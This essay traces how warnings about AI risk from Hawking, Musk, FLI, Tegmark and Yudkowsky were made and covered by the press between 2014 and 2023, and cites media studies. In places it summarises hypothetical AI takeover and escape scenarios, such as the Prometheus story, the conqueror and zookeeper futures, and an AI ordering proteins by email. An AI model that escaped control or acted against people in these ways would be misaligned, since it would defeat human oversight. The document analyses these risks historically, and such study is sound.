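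Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press. He said one could worry about an AI takeover, but it was "not that big of a worry for us." Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's own notice, nevertheless lists the BBC and CNET in its sample coverage.

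Not every headline was sensational. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* matched the letter's tone, though its subheading mentioned AI "developing beyond human control".

On 15 January Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for safety research, and said in a video that civilization might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. Popular Science then updated its account, admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. The headlines had been wrong about the letter but were more accurate about some of the people behind it. *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), a newsletter from the University of Georgia's AI institute, reported that FLI's website named human-level AI as its main focus at the time.

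Musk explained the gift by pointing to the signatures. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reproduced in Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). "I agree with them." He was relying on the specialists' credibility, whereas a celebrity usually lends credibility to specialists. Because he was famous, the headlines still focused on him, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015). Musk's own tweet that AI safety is "all fun & games until someone loses an I" matched their joking tone.

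#### What the money paid for

In July FLI chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Musk's donation covered $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker closely tied to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 after deciding that FLI would otherwise have to reject promising proposals. Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* reported that the grants ranged from about $36,000 to $340,000 and went mostly to teams at universities and companies. FLI set aside a further $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center.

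*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI's press release, describes three teams that would study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon would work on systems that explain their decisions to humans, and Michael Webb of Stanford on keeping the economic effects of AI beneficial. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted systems to detect when they face a situation their designers had not foreseen. The projects had little to do with robot uprisings, though one grant, to Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, was explicitly about superintelligence.

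GiveWell was pleased with the applications but described several problems. FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants had become too small to justify the effort. This may partly explain why the winning projects included little on deep learning, the method that later produced today's chatbots. GiveWell also thought the biggest risk was that the research would not help. Still, the competition was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety work, and FLI's letter and Musk's fame had both helped bring it about.

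The announcement coincided with the release of the film *Terminator Genisys*, and Tegmark, FLI's president, said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would happen. One report, from the Oxford Martin School, was nonetheless titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

### The July letter on autonomous weapons

Four weeks later FLI helped organize a letter about robots that kill people. Russell had the idea for it, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July.

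The letter concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) reproduces its opening paragraph, which gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, and also drones whose targets a human chooses. The signatories thought such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades" and warned that they could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

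This is a different danger from the one Hawking had described to the BBC:

| | Superintelligence (Hawking, December 2014) | Autonomous weapons (letter of July 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens? | AI redesigns itself and supersedes humans | A weapon finds and kills the people its owner wants dead |
| Who is in control? | Nobody | A government or a terrorist group |
| How clever is the machine? | Far cleverer than people | Clever enough to fly and recognize a target |
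| How soon? | He gave no date | Within years |
| What should people do? | He proposed nothing in the quoted answer | Ban the weapons |

A quadcopter that does exactly what a warlord wants does not have the alignment problem in the vacuum cleaner example. Solving the control problem would not stop the quadcopter and might make it more reliable.

News coverage made the two dangers look alike. GBH named Musk and Hawking before any AI researcher, although the signatories also included researchers from Google and Facebook. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, reported 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about 15 percent, were AI or robotics researchers. Future Timeline's *Autonomous weapons* (2015) showed a giant fighting robot, and Madan's article was headlined *Scientists warn of impending robot wars*. Someone who already pictured AI disaster as robots with guns, as Irene did in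 the earlier example, would have found nothing in this coverage to change her mind, although this time the picture was partly right.

The press was only partly responsible for the confusion. Hawking and his co-authors had discussed both weapons and superintelligence in a 2014 article, and Stop Killer Robots' *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* later reproduced its passage on weapons. FLI then promoted both causes in the same year with the same celebrities. This gave the weapons campaign famous supporters, but also made it harder for casual readers to see that Hawking was worried about something other than armies.

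The ban is still not in place. In late September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on governments to start negotiating a treaty in November, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Objections and replies

Many AI researchers thought the celebrities were worrying about the wrong thing, or worrying too early. In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody can usefully work on that problem when humans haven't landed there yet.

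Russell answered Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat and drink on arrival. He had a point, because companies were spending heavily on making AI more capable, while nobody was working to overpopulate Mars. But Ng could still ask whether safety research is possible before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like. In his research agenda, Russell was partly trying to show that it is, by listing problems that engineers could already study, such as the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner.

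Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, denied the danger outright in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015). "There won't be an intelligence explosion," he said, at least in the coming decades, and people could "easily change direction" if a new threat appeared. The last claim matters most, because people lose little by waiting if they can change direction quickly, but waiting could be disastrous if the solution takes decades, as Bostrom argued. Hawkins offered no evidence about how long a solution would take.

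Horvitz was optimistic in the same article for a different reason. He expected humans to be "very proactive" in how they deployed AI, so he didn't think they would lose control. His signing of the January letter is consistent with this view, since the letter called for that sort of effort. He agreed with Hawking that there was a problem but was more optimistic about how well people would respond to it.

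Selman gave Popular Science a technical reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence. In many computing problems, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. A problem with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. A program that must check every combination needs a machine a million times faster to handle 40 choices in the time it took to handle 20. In Bostrom's terms, an AI's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, may rise so steeply that extra effort brings only small gains. If improving an AI is this kind of problem, a sudden leap is less likely. The objection doesn't show that progress stops at human level, because brains face the same growth in combinations and manage with shortcuts.

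#### Counting experts

Early in 2015 the University of Georgia institute emailed a survey, which it admitted was unscientific, to students, alumni, faculty and associates, and got a little over 70 replies. About a third thought AI would at some point pose a significant threat to human existence, while 93 percent expected it to be beneficial overall and 66 percent thought research into its possible negative effects was worth funding. Of the 11 current or former faculty members who replied, 9 saw no existential threat. Together, the answers show that people can support safety research without expecting a catastrophe.

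In 2016 Etzioni asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are distinguished researchers, when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would arrive. Eighty of 193 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni combined the last two groups, concluded that 92.5 percent placed it "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a title to the effect that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

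Etzioni's figures don't support that title, because he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Researchers who expected it in 40 years would have chosen the same answer whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it. Three-quarters of those who replied thought it would come eventually. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote the reply mentioned earlier, whose title begins "Yes, We Are Worried". The survey is better evidence that superintelligence wasn't close, but neither Hawking nor Gates had claimed that it was.

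Scott Alexander thought the skeptics and the "believers" were closer than they sounded. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute reprinted in May 2015, he wrote that both camps wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic or ban AI research. The skeptics stressed the second point and the believers the first. This was a fair description of what many people on both sides wanted in 2015. It was easy to agree on because the research would cost only a few million dollars. Agreeing on anything that slowed the companies down would be much harder, and Musk had already said that he was inclined toward regulation.

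#### The Luddite award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes limits on technology companies, nominated Musk, Hawking and Gates for its "Luddite of the Year" award. The award is named after the English weavers who smashed machines in the early 19th century. According to Silicon UK, ITIF complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" make it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support funding for AI research. It also blamed three recent films for this, and separately criticized campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. The AI "alarmists" won the award in January 2016.

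The "Luddite" label doesn't fit the three men well. Gates had promoted an AI product during his Reddit session, Hawking spoke with the help of predictive software, and Musk had just funded dozens of AI research projects. In *Human Compatible*, Russell called this an odd definition of a Luddite, since it would also cover Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field who had voiced similar concerns.

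ITIF's argument about public support is more serious than the insult. Frightened voters could demand bad rules. GiveWell also saw some risk that attention to AI safety would lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance. But ITIF gave no evidence that the warnings had reduced funding for AI research.

### What Hawking and Gates said later

Hawking's later explanations of the danger were better than the sentence people remembered. At a conference in London in May 2015, he predicted that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years and said that people would then need to make sure "the computers have goals aligned with ours" (Symons, 2015, *Brace yourself, humanity!*). Both of his 2014 warnings had left out this point about goals. In a Reddit Q&A that October, he said that the real risk of AI was not malice but competence, since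 a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at achieving its goals, which might not match ours.

Two years later Hawking sounded bleaker. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that he had told *Wired* he feared AI might replace humans altogether once it could improve and replicate itself. He died on 14 March 2018. The next day Rediff's *AI debate* (2018) marked his death by quoting the sentence from the BBC interview, again without "I think". After ChatGPT appeared, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died* presented the same sentence as his last warning, although he had said it more than three years before his death and had given several warnings since.

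Gates became more specific about one danger in March 2016, when a Reddit user asked him whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. Gates replied that he had not seen a concrete proposal for how to regulate it but thought the idea worth discussing (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). His reason was that dangers of power "and eventually control" arise when "a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". He presented this as the view of Musk and Hawking, but Hawking mainly feared that nobody would be able to control AI, rather than that a few people would have too much power over it.

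In March 2023, after trying an early version of GPT-4, Gates returned to the question in an essay called *The Age of AI Has Begun*. He accepted that a machine might one day decide that humans were a threat or stop caring about them, but thought this was no more urgent than before the recent advances. That July, in *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable*, he concentrated on faked videos, cyberattacks, biased systems and lost jobs. He ranked his concerns in almost the same order as in his first answer on Reddit.

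## What the first warnings did to news coverage and online discussion

The headlines about killer robots in 2014 and 2015 were often more alarming than the statements behind them. Headlines alone don't show how common such coverage was, but several research teams measured it. They found that fear of losing control of AI became more common in the press, while coverage of AI as a whole stayed optimistic. On Twitter, talk of AI as a threat to human survival became popular around the end of 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings. It is harder to tell how much of this the two men caused, because AI research was advancing quickly and cinemas were showing films about dangerous machines in the same years.

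### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest record is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who doubted that people would lose control of AI. They searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found more than 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one.

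The workers used five-point scales to rate how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked which hopes or fears from a list it contained. The examples given for "loss of control" were Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*.

Coverage of AI was at its lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Fear of job losses and hope that AI would improve healthcare also increased.

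The tripling is based on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. They also counted a fear as present if only one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs counted did not express it. Requiring two votes removed these errors but missed 41 percent of the paragraphs that did express the fear. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The count may also include articles that mention the fear to dismiss it.

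Fast and Horvitz also looked for the same trend on Reddit, since newspaper articles are not public opinion. They trained a program on the coded paragraphs and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The program was right about 80 percent of the time in a sample of 100 posts. The share of posts about loss of control rose much as it had in the newspaper. This is good evidence that the subject had spread beyond one newspaper, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that more people believed dangerous AI might soon be possible, since people also post about fears they don't share.

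### How coverage can become more alarming and stay optimistic

In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "hysteria" about AI was all around, meaning exaggerated hopes for the technology as well as fears about jobs. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote that many computer scientists and technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with killer robots. He replied that research shows coverage is mostly positive and often uncritical.

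Both descriptions can be accurate, as an invented newspaper shows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 100 | 400 |
| Optimistic | 60 | 240 |
| Pessimistic | 25 | 100 |
| Neither | 15 | 60 |
| Articles that mention loss of control | 2 | 24 |
| Share that mention loss of control | 2 percent | 6 percent |

The overall tone is the same in both years, with 2.4 optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. The share of AI articles that mention loss of control has tripled, and the paper now publishes four times as many articles about AI, so the number that mention it has grown twelvefold. Someone who reads every article used to see the fear mentioned twice a year and now sees it twice a month. That reader could easily conclude that the paper had become alarmist, although 94 percent of its AI articles don't mention loss of control.

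An article can also fall into both groups, because Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a fear if a single paragraph did so, but judged its tone as a whole. A hopeful report on AI in hospitals that ends with Hawking's warning would count both as optimistic and as mentioning loss of control.

#### Who the reporters quoted

Much of the optimism came from companies promoting their products. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other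 senior managers. Academics made up about 17 percent (Reuters Institute, 2019), and government supplied about a sixth as many sources as industry.

Musk appeared in 12 percent of the British articles about AI. That figure doesn't measure how prominent his warnings were, because an article could mention him in connection with Tesla's cars. Human extinction was not among the main themes of either the right-leaning outlets, which emphasized economics and geopolitics, or the left-leaning ones, which emphasized discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy.

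Even the cheerful coverage may have prepared readers for part of the catastrophe argument. In a follow-up article, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined how reporters' choice of sources and comparisons shapes what readers expect of AI. They argued that the coverage built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that could together solve nearly any problem. A reader who believes this, even one who has read no warnings, is close to accepting the argument's first step, that machines may surpass people at nearly everything.

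### What happened on Twitter

People usually learn about a hazard from others, and each person or news outlet that passes the information on can make the hazard seem bigger or smaller. This is the central idea of the "social amplification of risk", a framework that researchers developed in the 1980s. The process often starts with an accident, and the framework also covers the later effects of a scare, such as new laws and institutions.

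In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that Twitter users associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attributed it to experts who took public positions rather than to any actual disaster. There had been earlier accidents with automated systems, such as the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices into a brief plunge, but talk of existential risk took off more than four years later.

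Whether the people who gave these warnings were qualified to be called experts is open to dispute. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the warnings of 2014 to 2018 and called the speakers prestigious commentators with undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos named Hawking and Musk as popularizers of doomsday scenarios who influenced the debate on AI policy. Both accounts attribute the fear to public statements.

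Neri and Cozman's evidence is mainly about timing. They acknowledged that showing how the fear spread would require a further study of the network of users who passed it on. Without that study, their evidence can't rule out that many users were reacting independently to the same news about AI, or to a film.

#### What AI enthusiasts tweeted in 2017

Two years after the first wave of warnings, Twitter users who wrote about AI were still mostly positive. Manikonda and Kambhampati (*Tweeting AI*, 2017) collected about 200,000 tweets by 33,000 users who had used hashtags such as #ai and #machinelearning in February 2017. They compared these with tweets by 9,851 "experts", whom they found by starting with 100 known specialists and searching the accounts they followed. They measured emotion with LIWC, a program that counts positive and negative words.

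They concluded that both groups were positive but that experts were more negative than the general users. Their own figures complicate this:

| | Positive words (score) | Negative words (score) | Positive ÷ negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 0.82 | 0.248 | 3.3 |
| Experts | 3.25 | 0.60 | 5.4 |

The experts used more than twice as many negative words as the general users but about four times as many positive ones, so their ratio of negative to positive words was lower. Word counts also can't distinguish a negative tweet about human extinction from one about software that keeps crashing.

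The largest share of the general users' tweets about AI, 37 percent, concerned the effects of automation on the future, with words such as "jobs", "business" and "change". The experts tweeted most about technical work, which accounted for 25 percent of their tweets about AI. Manikonda and Kambhampati also listed the ten words most closely associated with "robots" in each group. "Killer" was second on the experts' list, and "rogue" was tenth on the general users' list. The experts' list also included "tropes", so some experts may have been discussing killer robots as a cliché.

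The general users did not represent the public well, since their most common occupations included manager, entrepreneur and consultant. Every tweet came from one month in 2017, so the study can't show whether the warnings had changed what people wrote.

### Rival explanations for the rise in attention

Commentators at the time gave Musk, Hawking and Bostrom the credit. In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened by observing that the two men's comments and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing" with the idea of an existential threat. But several other things happened in those years that could have had a similar effect, and each should have left a different pattern in the coverage:

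| Possible cause | When | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Gradually, from about 2009 | A steady rise in all AI coverage, hopeful and fearful |
| *Transcendence* | April 2014 | A brief rise that spring |
| Musk at MIT, Hawking on the BBC | October and December 2014 | A jump within days, in articles and tweets that name them |
| *Ex Machina*, in which an android manipulates a man in order to escape | January 2015 in Britain, April 2015 in the United States | A rise in Britain about three months before one in America |
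| *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI built to keep the peace attacks humanity | Spring 2015 | A brief rise, mostly in film pages |
| AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol | March 2016 | A rise in reports about the match |

The AlphaGo match is the easiest to rule out as the original cause, because it took place more than a year after Neri and Cozman's turning point. It can't explain much of the *New York Times* trend either, because that record ends two months later.

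*Transcendence* also looks like a weak explanation on its own. It came out two quarters too early, and the article that Hawking and his co-authors tied to it received only modest attention. The later films are harder to rule out. If "after the fourth quarter of 2014" means from January 2015 onward, the turning point coincides with the British release of *Ex Machina* and with FLI's first open letter. Fast and Horvitz also gave their workers that film as an example of loss of control, so a review of it could have counted as a sign of public fear. In a later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri treats films and warnings as forces that "converged", which is plausible but leaves open how much each contributed.

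Deep learning is the most serious alternative explanation for the rise in AI coverage. The sharp rise began five years before Musk's tweets, when neural networks, the kind of program used in deep learning, were making a comeback. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, but mentioned this comeback and a front-page *New York Times* story about a 2009 meeting at Asilomar in California. At that meeting, which Horvitz had helped to lead, computer scientists discussed whether research that might lead to a loss of human control needed limits. Their warning reached the front page without a celebrity's involvement.

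Better technology probably explains most of the growth in coverage. It less easily explains why existential risk became popular on Twitter at one particular moment, because the technology improved over several years. But the better technology may also have caused the warnings. In Galanos's account, AI revived after 2010 and the warnings followed. If Musk spoke out because of what he had seen of the new systems, then deep learning frightened people partly through his warning, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

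Weekly counts would help to separate the explanations, because yearly totals group Gates's Reddit answer, both open letters and two of the films together under 2015. AlphaGo is a useful comparison because it was a spectacular advance that didn't depend on a celebrity's warning to get attention. If talk of extinction rose as much in March 2016 as in late 2014, advances alone may be enough to cause such a rise. Records of who shared what with whom would show whether users got the idea from Musk and Hawking. The simplest check would be to reread the 231 mentions in the *New York Times* and note whether a warning, a film, a research result or an accident prompted each one, which might take an afternoon.

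On the existing evidence, the warnings probably influenced when people on Twitter began to talk about extinction and whom they quoted. Advances in AI probably did more than the warnings to increase total coverage. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

These studies describe the press before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles and more than 49,000 sentences about AI. Coverage increased tenfold, and language of danger and warning took up a larger share of it. The study identified this language with FrameNet, a database that links words to the situations they describe, such as a warning or a risky situation.

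They thought coverage had moved toward caution and "perhaps even alarmism". They also noticed more references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" that didn't explain what the danger was. A reader of such articles could become more worried without learning whether to worry about jobs, weapons or loss of control. One weakness of the method is that it counts "safe" as language of risk, so a company's assurance that its product is safe can raise the total.

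British headlines changed too. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) cites a study by Roe and Perkins of headlines from the first five months of 2023, in which "impending danger" was the most common theme, with 248 headlines, or 37 percent. But "danger" doesn't necessarily mean extinction, and headlines tend to be more dramatic than the articles below them. Comparing this figure with Fast and Horvitz's therefore can't show that fear of losing control had grown since 2016.

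Horváthová studied how British newspapers portrayed AI as an existential risk between ChatGPT's release and 30 May 2023. She interpreted selected articles closely instead of counting them, and disclosed her left-wing politics and her doubt that the media are independent of corporate and government power. In a trial run, she found that one event could dominate the headlines for several months. She also found that many articles containing her search terms mentioned existential risk only in passing, so simple keyword counts will exaggerate how much the press discusses the subject. Her definition of existential risk includes autonomous weapons, which repeats the 2015 confusion between FLI's two causes.

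The tone still depends on the topic. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), a study of 703 outlets, found that coverage was more reserved in articles about regulation and security. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies of AI in the news, which found that coverage was mostly positive and emphasized economics. Most of that research predates the chatbots, but it suggests that the alarm of 2023 was added to a long record of favorable business news.

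*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from many countries by the type of AI risk they reported and found that the share devoted to each type, except for privacy and security, differed significantly between countries. Results from one American newspaper or six British outlets may therefore not hold elsewhere. A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), noted that earlier research on AI in the news had mostly mapped general themes and tone, with little attention to risks.

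ChatGPT gave people on social media more immediate things to worry about, because anyone could try it. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from theoretical to practical concerns in 368,359 tweets from the first period of ChatGPT's use. *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence* (Hara, Kim and colleagues) compares experts' posts on X, formerly Twitter, with the public's replies. Such replies would have shown what Musk's audience made of his warning when he tweeted about Bostrom's book, but nobody collected them systematically.

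## From Life 3.0 in 2017 to the warnings of 2023

In August 2017 Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led FLI, published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about what AI might do to life on Earth and beyond. It described a dozen possible futures, several of them pleasant. The warnings of spring 2023, after ChatGPT's release, were much narrower. FLI asked AI laboratories to pause, Yudkowsky asked the world to shut them down, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. Leading AI researchers and company heads were now giving warnings themselves. This made it harder to call the people giving warnings uninformed, so critics more often asked what those people stood to gain.

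### Twelve futures and a secret team

The title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria (Life 1.0) get both their bodies and their behavior from evolution. Humans (Life 2.0) can learn new behavior but can't redesign their bodies much. Life 3.0 could redesign both.

Tegmark opens Life 3.0 with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. Prometheus first earns money by doing small paid tasks online. The team then uses it to make films, found companies and win influence over news and politics, until the team in effect runs the world. The danger in this story is that a few people have too much power, since the team never loses control of Prometheus. Gates also mentioned this danger on Reddit in 2016. Tegmark considers how Prometheus might escape from its makers only later in the book.

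His fifth chapter describes what might come after superintelligence, or instead of it:

| Future | Who is in charge | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | No single power | They live freely alongside superintelligent machines |
| Egalitarian utopia | No single power | They share the wealth equally |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI | They live well under strict rules |
| Protector god | An AI that mostly stays out of sight | It steps in only to prevent disasters |
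| Gatekeeper | People, within limits | An AI stops them from building another superintelligence, and does little else |
| Enslaved god | People | They confine a superintelligence and use its inventions |
| Zookeeper | An AI | It keeps a few of them, like animals in a zoo |
| Conquerors | An AI | It kills them all |
| Descendants | AIs | They die out peacefully and regard the machines as their children |
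| 1984 | A surveillance state | It watches them constantly |
| Reversion | People | They give up advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | They wipe themselves out |

Humans die out in three of the twelve futures. An AI clearly acts against human wishes in only two, the conqueror and zookeeper futures. These counts don't measure probability, because Tegmark could have split one future into two or merged others. But a reader of *Life 3.0* would learn that AI could go badly in ways that have nothing to do with robots, and that it could also go well. Tegmark also explained that the risk comes from machines whose goals differ from ours, not from malice or consciousness. Musk's demon metaphor and Hawking's BBC interview had left this out.

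#### Promotion, endorsements and sales

FLI helped promote its president's book. It commissioned a YouTube video on myths and facts about superintelligence, released a podcast, and ran an online survey on which future readers wanted. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer thought it noble but naive to invite readers to choose, and complained that the website was "chockablock with promo material for the book."

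Hawking and Musk both supplied blurbs for *Life 3.0*. Musk also told his Twitter followers that it was "worth reading", as he had with *Superintelligence* three years earlier. By 2017 he had given $10 million to the author's organization. Barack Obama included *Life 3.0* among his favorite books of 2018, more than a year after it was published. His endorsement may have been more persuasive to people who distrusted technology entrepreneurs.

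The hardcover of *Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the general *New York Times* bestseller list and appeared on the monthly business list in September and October 2017. That was a broader success than *Superintelligence* had on the science list. But *Life 3.0* was also much easier to read and had a trade publisher, Knopf, so its sales are no better a measure of Musk's influence than the sales of *Superintelligence* were.

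#### What reviewers picked out

Many headlines were about machines taking over. The *Guardian*'s headline for the historian Yuval Noah Harari's review ended "we are ignoring the AI apocalypse", the *Wall Street Journal* used "When Machines Run Amok", and the *Telegraph* asked how scared people should be. A *Christian Science Monitor* reviewer expected much of the book to "quietly terrify" readers, though Tegmark probably did not intend this. *Publishers Weekly* found a tension between his call for research on controlling superintelligence and his admission that control might be almost impossible.

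The *Kirkus Reviews* critic thought Max Tegmark's solutions to mass unemployment in *Life 3.0* were a stretch. Stuart Russell, writing in *Nature*, discussed the book's hopeful idea that life might flourish throughout the universe for billions of years because of decisions people make now. Editors usually write the headlines, so the apocalyptic headlines on some reviews are better evidence of what editors expected to attract readers than of what the reviewers thought.

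Two other books covered the risks of AI before ChatGPT was released. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI at about one in ten over the next century.

### The pause letter

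OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, but most people first heard of it on 29 March.

The letter contains four questions. The first two are whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away all the jobs. Only the last two concern superintelligence. They are whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization." The signatories wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. One signatory, Musk, owned Twitter and announced his own AI company that July.

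The letter quoted OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now." During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop soon. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computer clusters, marks that identify AI-generated material, and liability for harm. FLI's precedents for stopping dangerous work were human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

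Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Someone shared the letter online before its planned release, and pranksters added false names. Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company Meta, had to deny that he had signed. FLI also admitted that some real signatories had hedged their support.

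The letter had over 1,100 signatories at launch and 27,565 by 5 May. FLI put Bengio first on its list of prominent names, followed by Russell and then Bart Selman, who had said in 2015 that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us." Musk was fourth and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak fifth. The press could have reported the letter as a warning from leading AI scientists, but much of it still focused on the celebrities. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Musk and Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* did put Bengio in the headline, but Mila is his own institute.

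No laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Gates declined to sign because he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. FLI responded to the worry that rivals abroad would catch up by arguing that six months was too short for that and that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system. But a pause too short for rivals to catch up may also be too short to solve the safety problem. FLI conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

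### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On the same day, 29 March, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay by Yudkowsky, who had not signed the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it."

Yudkowsky thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. His argument was that nobody knows how to make a machine care about people, and a machine that doesn't care about them will use the matter they are made of for something else. He thought it could start building without robots, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.

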